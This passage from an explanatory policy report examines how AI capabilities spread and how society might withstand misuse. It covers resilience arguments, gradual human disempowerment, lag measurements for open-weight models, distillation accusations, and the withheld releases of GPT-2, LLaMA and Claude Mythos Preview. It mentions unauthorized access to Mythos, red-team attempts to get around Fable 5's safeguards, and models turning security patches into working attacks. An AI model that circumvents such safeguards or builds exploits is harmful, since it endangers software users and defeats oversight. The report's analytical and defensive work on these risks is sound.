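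They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, which they plan to repeat with newer models, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had already admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

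### Resilience

If powerful models are widely available, people need defences that work against attackers who have them. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid outsiders to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing updates that fix flaws, rather than keeping people off computers. These measures help protect people regardless of who wrote a worm or how they learned to write it.

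The same approach could work in biology. Someone using a model to make a pathogen must still get materials, use specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI, to find the gaps before an attacker does. Narayanan's slides extend resilience to institutions, including a free press and equitable labour markets.

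None of this requires stopping an idea from spreading. A policy of keeping AI from people who would misuse it can fail all at once if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, and those who relied on it may have no other defense ready. However, Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every restriction. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars review one another's work, adds that their argument against drastic measures does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

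### A software flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher using a new AI model discovers a class of flaw that nobody has looked for before: many programs mishandle a certain kind of damaged image file in a way that lets an attacker take over the computer. The researcher privately tells the makers of the most widely used image software and collects a reward. The makers write a patch, then search for similar mistakes with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program malformed data until something breaks. They have the source code, so they can search more thoroughly than most attackers. Once they release the patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what the flaw was.

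Suppose a million machines run the software. Most update themselves within a week, which leaves 200,000 unpatched in places such as hospitals, factories and town halls. If the operators patch half of the remaining machines every month, about 3,000 are still vulnerable six months later. If they take six months to patch half, 100,000 are still vulnerable, even though knowledge of the flaw has spread no further.

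Restricting the model can help too, but how much depends on how quickly operators install patches. Suppose attackers need the same model to turn the flaw into a working attack, and its developer keeps it from them for another three months. When the attacks begin, the quick operators have 25,000 vulnerable machines left and the slow ones have about 141,000. Operators who can't patch a machine can still disconnect it from the internet and keep backups.

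Anthropic gave some defenders such a head start in 2026 with its Mythos Preview model. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient, because many schools, hospitals and small government agencies lack the capacity to defend themselves. They want AI-assisted security testing to reach these organisations too, and rewards for finding flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

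### Attackers do not wait for institutions

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a lone attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, however slowly everyone else adopts it. They expect slow economic change because organisations are slow, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. Fuzzers, which anyone could download, have long found software flaws at a scale that no person could match, yet they became mainly defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

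Kapoor and Narayanan's position depends on organisations being slow to adopt AI but quick to defend against it. A hospital that takes years to buy an AI tool may take just as long to replace vulnerable software, and for the same reasons. They acknowledge that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is not known for handling these well. They would rather improve the government than rely on emergency powers over AI companies, which appeal to officials because the executive can use them on its own. This is a good long-term aim, but defenders will have to deal with next year's models using the institutions that exist then.

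### How fast people are adopting AI

Narayanan and Kapoor studied about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and the two researchers expected adoption to stay slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that they looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. The project's forecasters, who expect AI to transform the world much sooner, cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, something the doctors could do without their hospitals buying anything. In the group's view, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face few obstacles to using their own models.

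The 2025 guide responds that having access to AI is different from relying on it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT users first got "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% used them on any given day. In a medical association's survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

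Those figures are too old to show how much people use AI now, but the distinction is still useful. Hours of use are a reasonable guide to AI's effects on jobs but a poor guide to who makes decisions. As the AI Futures Project points out, an official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

Newer evidence also counts against the prediction that people will adopt AI cautiously where mistakes would be serious. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This strengthens the case for resilience, but also makes it less likely that caution will leave enough time to build it.

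### Losing control by adopting AI

People could also lose control through adoption. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human influence could wear away without any single breakthrough or sudden escape by an AI system. Each decision to use AI might look sensible to the person making it.

They start from why economies and governments serve people at all. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore people's interests for long. AI could weaken both kinds of influence:

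1. AI does more work at lower cost, and companies that refuse to use it lose business to those that do.
2. Workers earn a smaller share of income, so they have less bargaining power and less to spend.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI businesses and use AI for jobs that officials and soldiers once did, so they depend less on the public.
4. Those who gain from AI use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes it easier to replace still more people.
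5. People can still vote and buy things, but their choices matter less, and going back would mean giving up systems that everyone now depends on.

If people handed over 7% of their remaining decisions to AI each year, no single year would look like giving up control, but after ten years they would make only 48% of the decisions they make today, and after thirty years only 11%.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Narayanan notes in his slides that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, whereas forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. This is good evidence that jobs can survive the automation of some of their tasks, but not that the people in those jobs will keep control. To keep control, they need to understand what an AI system is doing and be able to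 refuse it. For example, a government can switch off the AI in its tax office only if it still has people who know how to collect taxes without it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could deprive AI companies of their customers and political support. This would slow the process, though perhaps only after a lot of harm.

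The remedies overlap with resilience, but they are much broader than patching software. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a version of the risk in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford necessities, and concludes that managing it would depend in large part on how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues would also moderate the growth of AI's influence, and they think prevention would need international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

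### What would count against each side

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. Both teams agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if someone builds and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams expected high benchmark scores, so those would not show which view is right. If AI scored well on tests for years but still could not reliably book a flight, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

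Both teams also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. An earlier discovery would show that this forecast was too cautious, but Narayanan and Kapoor write in the 2025 guide that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects rather than slow progress. If no breakthrough can count against their view, it has to be tested in other ways.

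They predicted in the 2025 essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, because so much depends on chance. The AI Futures Project replies that people have passed such apparent limits before. Philip Tetlock, a political scientist, identified "superforecasters" who did better than anyone before them, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better than individuals. The forecasting prediction will be wrong if AI clearly outperforms trained teams.

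The group makes the same point about persuasion, arguing that someone who knew only one village could not have predicted a speaker as charismatic as Ronald Reagan. An experiment testing this forecast would have to show that people acted against their own interests rather than simply changed their minds.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to test because no single event would reveal it. It would become less likely if governments and companies regularly withdrew AI systems that served people badly, and workers kept their share of income as AI spread. It would become more likely if officials wanted to withdraw a harmful system but could no longer manage without it. Researchers could track such signs country by country. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using indicators to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to the risks of advanced AI.

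## How fast AI ideas and capabilities spread

All five views depend on how long a developer can keep an advance to itself. Toner's adaptation buffer is useful only if defenders have time to act, while the founders of Mechanize expect rivals to make the same advance at almost the same time. The lag between one developer reaching a capability and others reaching it depends partly on how the advance gets out.

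### How an advance leaves its developer

AI ideas spread most directly through publication. In June 2017 researchers at Google published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, a neural network design that processes all the words of a passage at once instead of one after another. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. A year later OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model (the T stands for "transformer"). *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives the transformer as an example of progress shared across the field.

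A published method still takes resources to use. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights, and few groups had the chips and engineers to reproduce it. DeepMind and a few other large companies trained comparable models over the next two years, but outside researchers could not get the weights of one until Meta shared those of OPT-175B in May 2022. EleutherAI, a research collective that had set out to reproduce GPT-3, got as far as a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

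Researchers also take ideas with them when they change employers. In mid-2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left Google for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. A contract can stop researchers from taking documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed. It is hard to know how much information spreads this way, because neither employer has a reason to publish it. Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from Apple employees it might hire.

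Competitors can also work out a method from a finished product. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. It had trained the model to reason at length before answering, by rewarding reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users, but competitors could see that o1 did much better than earlier models on hard mathematics and code. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched o1 with R1, and published the weights and an account of the training. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others identify the key advances, copy them and close the gap.

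The four months run from o1's release to the release of an open equivalent. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders estimate that OpenAI had kept o1 secret for about 10 months before releasing it. That makes about 14 months from OpenAI's early work to the open equivalent. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the method.

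DeepSeek may have used OpenAI's own models to build R1. According to Just Security, a law and policy site, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024. When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. R1 therefore shows how soon a competitor can match a released product, but not how much of the work DeepSeek did by inferring OpenAI's methods rather than using its models' outputs.

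There is less public evidence about theft than about the other ways AI ideas and capabilities spread. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer, accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Known cases are a poor guide to how common theft is, because the most successful thefts go undetected.

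Finally, a competitor may make the same discovery independently. In March 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the result before it was published. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI little more than a year earlier, so those two companies may not have discovered it separately, and rumours may have passed between any of the three.

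### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Developers can give their model some of a stronger model's abilities by training it on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. They don't need to know how the stronger model was trained, but they do need access to its answers, so they can't distil a model that only its own developer can use.

Early in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the accusation officially in an advisory, naming those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop reports that the agencies counted millions of exchanges with American models and concluded that the campaigns "form the core" of the companies' development strategy. The advisory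 dates the campaigns to late 2024 and lists which models each company used and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

China had already rejected similar accusations in the spring. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The embassy also said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, so the technique is not suspicious in itself.

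A count of requests can show that a company copied answers, but not how much the copying improved its model. When the agencies call distillation "core", they are making a claim about that improvement. The accusers have an interest in this claim because it suggests that Chinese companies could not keep up on their own. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios. His prediction can be tested, because if American companies block most distillation and the lag hardly changes, distillation was not the core.

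Buck and Anders also think that developers probably used a lot of distillation to train open-weight models, but they instead conclude that these developers' methods are further behind than their models' scores suggest.

### What researchers have measured

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with the best models of any kind. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and everyone gets its capabilities on the day it is released.

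Three organisations have published much of the recent evidence. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one index and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and then published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

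| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2's overall level | About 6 months |
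| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |

For its May figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test was lenient, counting an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs in which Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores. Requiring a strictly higher score would have raised the average lag from four months to six.

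The rise from three months to four may not be real. The exact figure for October 2025 was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and it covered a much longer period. The lag also varied widely within that period. For example, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, including one where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so open-weight models had been catching up. AISI did little to optimize the open-weight models' performance, so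 the real lag may have been slightly shorter. Epoch AI's later figure of 6 to 7 months comes from different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it does not show whether the lag has grown again.

The choice of tests matters even more in CAISI's results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier. On CAISI's own set, which included private tests, it was about eight months behind. V4 Pro correctly answered 90% of a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%.

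Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and the questions sometimes end up in its training data. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its own figures may therefore understate the lag. CAISI committed to its set of tests beforehand, which made it harder to pick ones that would make a Chinese model look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions to check its setup. Eight months is therefore a better estimate of that model's lag than two.

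### Why months and points can disagree

The leader's advantage can be measured in months, as the time since it reached the follower's current ability, or in points, as how much higher it scores now.

The gap in scores between a leading AI developer and a follower can change a lot while the lag in months barely changes. Suppose the leader's score rises by one point a month and the follower is always six points, and therefore six months, behind. The leader then releases a model that scores 10 points higher. The next day the follower is 16 points behind, but its model still matches the leader's from six months earlier. If the leader's score then stays flat for six months while the follower gains 15 points, the gap shrinks to one point. The lag is still six months, because the leader passed the follower's present score six months ago.

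Something like the first half of this example happened in 2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. But by then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. On the private software test, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. On one set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, the gap was only 98.6% to 99.5%, because there was almost no room left for improvement. The effect of a six-month lag could thus range from very large to hardly any, depending on the kind of work.

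The lag in months also does not predict when a follower will match the leader's newest model. AISI warned that it could not tell from its results whether open-weight models would make the same large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later in July, a joint test by the two governments' institutes, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed Moonshot AI's newest model "significantly below" the latest frontier models.

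### What outsiders cannot see

Public measurements of the lag between competitors count from the day each model becomes available for testing. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it privately and releases it in June, and a competitor releases an equal model in October. The measured lag is four months, but if the competitor released its model as soon as it was ready, the real lag is nine. A model that its developer never releases may not appear in the figures, and Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models.

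Companies have sometimes kept models private for longer than the public lag. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and held o1 back for longer. They think competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner, which would make lag estimates based on public releases more accurate. But a company with a secure lead would have less reason to release its models quickly.

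Buck also tried to estimate how much insiders know that outsiders don't. He asked himself how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as a job at a leading AI company. His answer was about 2.5 months, close to the median answer of the company staff he had asked.

This is a guess, and Buck is an unusual outsider who often talks to people at the companies. He was also judging how useful the information would be for making AI safe. He thinks the most important things insiders know are about safety training and how it is applied to current models, and that technical advances have mattered less. For a competitor who wants to build a model, technical advances could easily matter more. The details of a training run might save a rival engineer many months, even if they are of little use to a safety researcher.

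### How much of a lead is secret

Mertens and colleagues tried to find out how much developers gain from their own methods, how much from methods everyone shares, and how much from using more compute. They compared the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They left out models like o1 that reason at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while reasoning.

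They fitted this equation to the data:

log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), where *y* is the model's score. The "period" term measures how much better models from a later period do than earlier models with the same compute, whoever made them. The "developer" term measures how much better one company's models do than small developers' models with the same compute. The remainder covers everything specific to a single model.

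Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so any other gain can be converted into compute. Models from the last period gained 0.69 over those from the first, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so this shared progress was about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold gain that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite.

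The same conversion expresses the "secret sauce" in terms of compute. Microsoft's gain of 1.41 made its compute about 61 times as effective as a small developer's, while DeepSeek's gain made its compute only 2.3 times as effective. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for who made each model and when, a model near the top of the range among the main developers got 41 times as much from its compute as one near the bottom.

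Shared progress and developers' own methods matter less at the frontier, because compute grew so much more there. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. Compute contributed 2.9 to the change in the score's log-odds, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3. These add up to 3.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

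Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Companies get different results from the same compute, but their results should be similar if every good method reached every company within months.

This evidence is indirect because the equation doesn't include when ideas passed from one company to another. The developer term also covers anything a company does consistently better, such as preparing data or learning from stronger models. For example, Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had generated. Some of Microsoft's apparent proprietary advantage may therefore come from distillation, which is one way capabilities spread.

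The estimates are also least certain for the companies whose secrets matter most. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the margin of error is so wide that their advantage over small developers could be zero. The compute figures for many closed models are outside estimates, although excluding those models did not change the main results. The data also exclude reasoning models, so they leave out the most striking recent case of a method spreading quickly, from OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1.

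Followers can catch up in capabilities quickly even when methods spread slowly. A follower can match the leader's score without learning how the leader achieved it, by distilling the leader's model, finding a different method or spending more.

### What spreads and what stays

Frontier capabilities reach ordinary users quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. This is partly because developers have learned to do the same work with far less compute. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among the main developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

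Some kinds of misuse don't require the most capable model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that trailed the frontier by 6 to 7 months in hacking, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

A follower can also reach a given level with much less compute than the leader used. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. The two models scored 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, a difference within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If progress shared across the field cuts the compute needed threefold a year, it would account for a saving of only about 1.7 times over that period. The remaining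 factor of nearly seven must have other sources, perhaps distillation, Moonshot's own methods or training aimed at public benchmarks.

Mertens and colleagues think a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute. With more compute, a company can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers, even after competitors have learned its methods. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. If Mertens and colleagues are right, developers with little compute can expect to reach today's frontier within months, but the leaders will usually have advanced further by then.

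## What happened when developers withheld a model

A developer with a lead of a few months can withhold a model while others prepare for it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, Meta with LLaMA in 2023 and Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

| | GPT-2 | LLaMA | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer feared | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Misuse in general | Cyberattacks |
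| What it withheld | Weights of the larger versions | Weights, except from approved researchers | All access, except for chosen organisations |
| How others got the capability | Two graduates trained a copy | Someone posted the weights online | Other developers built comparable models |
| How long that took | 6 months | 1 week | 3 weeks for a closed model, 7 months for an open-weight one |
| What people did with the time | Studied misuse and detection | Almost nothing | Found and fixed software flaws, built safeguards |

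### GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 and described how it worked, but published the weights of only the smallest of four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November. OpenAI hoped this "staged release" would give people time to study each version before a stronger one came out.

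Many AI researchers objected. They usually upload the full model with a paper, but OpenAI had not, so nobody could check the result. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science. Others suspected a publicity stunt.

As Shevlane points out, a staged release depends on coordination, because it fails if anyone else builds the model and publishes it. In June an undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and his copy turned out to be weaker than the original. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published the weights of their own full-size version. They estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing,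 which Google had given them free. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, most of which had kept their copies private.

OpenAI used the time to let outside researchers study the larger versions. In November it reported that people found GPT-2's text convincing, that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts came from GPT-2 and the detector misclassified 5% of both generated and genuine posts, it would catch 95 generated posts and wrongly flag 495 genuine ones.

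The lack of known misuse could mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, or that the smaller versions weren't good enough to be worth misusing. Shevlane's interviews can't settle this, because he studied how researchers govern the sharing of their work and did not try to establish how serious the risks were. He concludes that people who wanted more caution had some minor successes but met resistance from other researchers and the field's institutions. The staged release did give OpenAI practice for restricting its next model, GPT-3, which people could use only through the company's own servers.

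### LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It published a paper and some code but gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. Meta said it wanted to prevent misuse. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them.

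Approving each recipient is a weak control when every recipient gets a complete copy. If each of 500 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that none of them did would be less than 1%. Requiring recipients to sign a licence doesn't help much, because someone who leaks the file is unlikely to care about the licence, and the people who download the leaked copy never signed it.

Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 training the same model to follow instructions.

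Meta kept accepting applications from researchers and sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies. In June two US senators asked Mark Zuckerberg how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, which almost anyone, including most businesses, could download. It is unclear how much the leak contributed to this change. Meta already favoured openness more than its main competitors did, but the leak had shown how much outside programmers would do with its models for free.

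### Claude Mythos Preview

A draft blog post about Claude Mythos Preview leaked in late March 2026, about two weeks before the model's planned announcement, because of human error and a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned that models would soon exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. The leak first revealed to the public that the model existed, but it did not give anyone access to it.

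According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in credits to use the model and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

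In June the company invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to the model on the day it was announced and were still using it two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly did not use it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through one of its suppliers, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). This was a serious failure for a model that the company considered too dangerous to sell. But it was less damaging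 than the LLaMA leak, because the intruders were using the model on Anthropic's servers, where the company could shut them out.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Its May update gave no total for how many of these the partners had fixed. In open-source software, the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

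Few of the flaws had been fixed. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws of all kinds that the company had reported to open-source projects, and only 97 known fixes. Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Others were overwhelmed, and a few had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

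The security company VulnCheck looked at the figures five months into the project, after the 90 days had passed. It counted 202 fixes among roughly 2,500 reported flaws, so the share fixed had risen only from 6% to 8%. Maintainers had fixed at most 13% of the flaws reported by 22 May, assuming all 202 fixes were for those flaws. Unannounced fixes could raise these figures, but much of the delay probably comes from a lack of people to do the work.

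Organisations that could repair their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Businesses also patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic sold publicly. For many defenders, then, having staff who could write and install fixes mattered more than access to the most powerful model.

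The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it. The company has a good reason to hide the details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But outsiders can't check most of its claims until the fixes arrive, and most fixes haven't arrived yet.

### How long the lead lasted

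Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, told Platformer in April that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | The UK's AISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, as comparable at hacking | 3 weeks |
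| 9 June | Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was clearly weaker at hacking | 14 weeks |
| 23 October | Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services | 6½ months |
| November | Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 7 months |

On the first of these dates, Willison (2026) remarked that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was available to everyone. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If the two models were equally capable, Anthropic's restriction on Mythos kept that capability from the public for at most three weeks.

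Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) disputes that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had equal cyber capabilities. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and some tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. After combining about 15 tests, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 only 2 to 3 months ahead. The margins of error overlap (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), but Anthropic probably had a lead in turning known flaws into working attacks.

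Anthropic gave up part of that lead itself by releasing Fable 5, which it built from the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. If a request to Fable 5 seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older and weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, yet a week before launch it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. Outside testers were offered rewards for finding a general way around the new safeguards and found none in over 1,000 hours, though AISI made some progress towards one in a brief trial.

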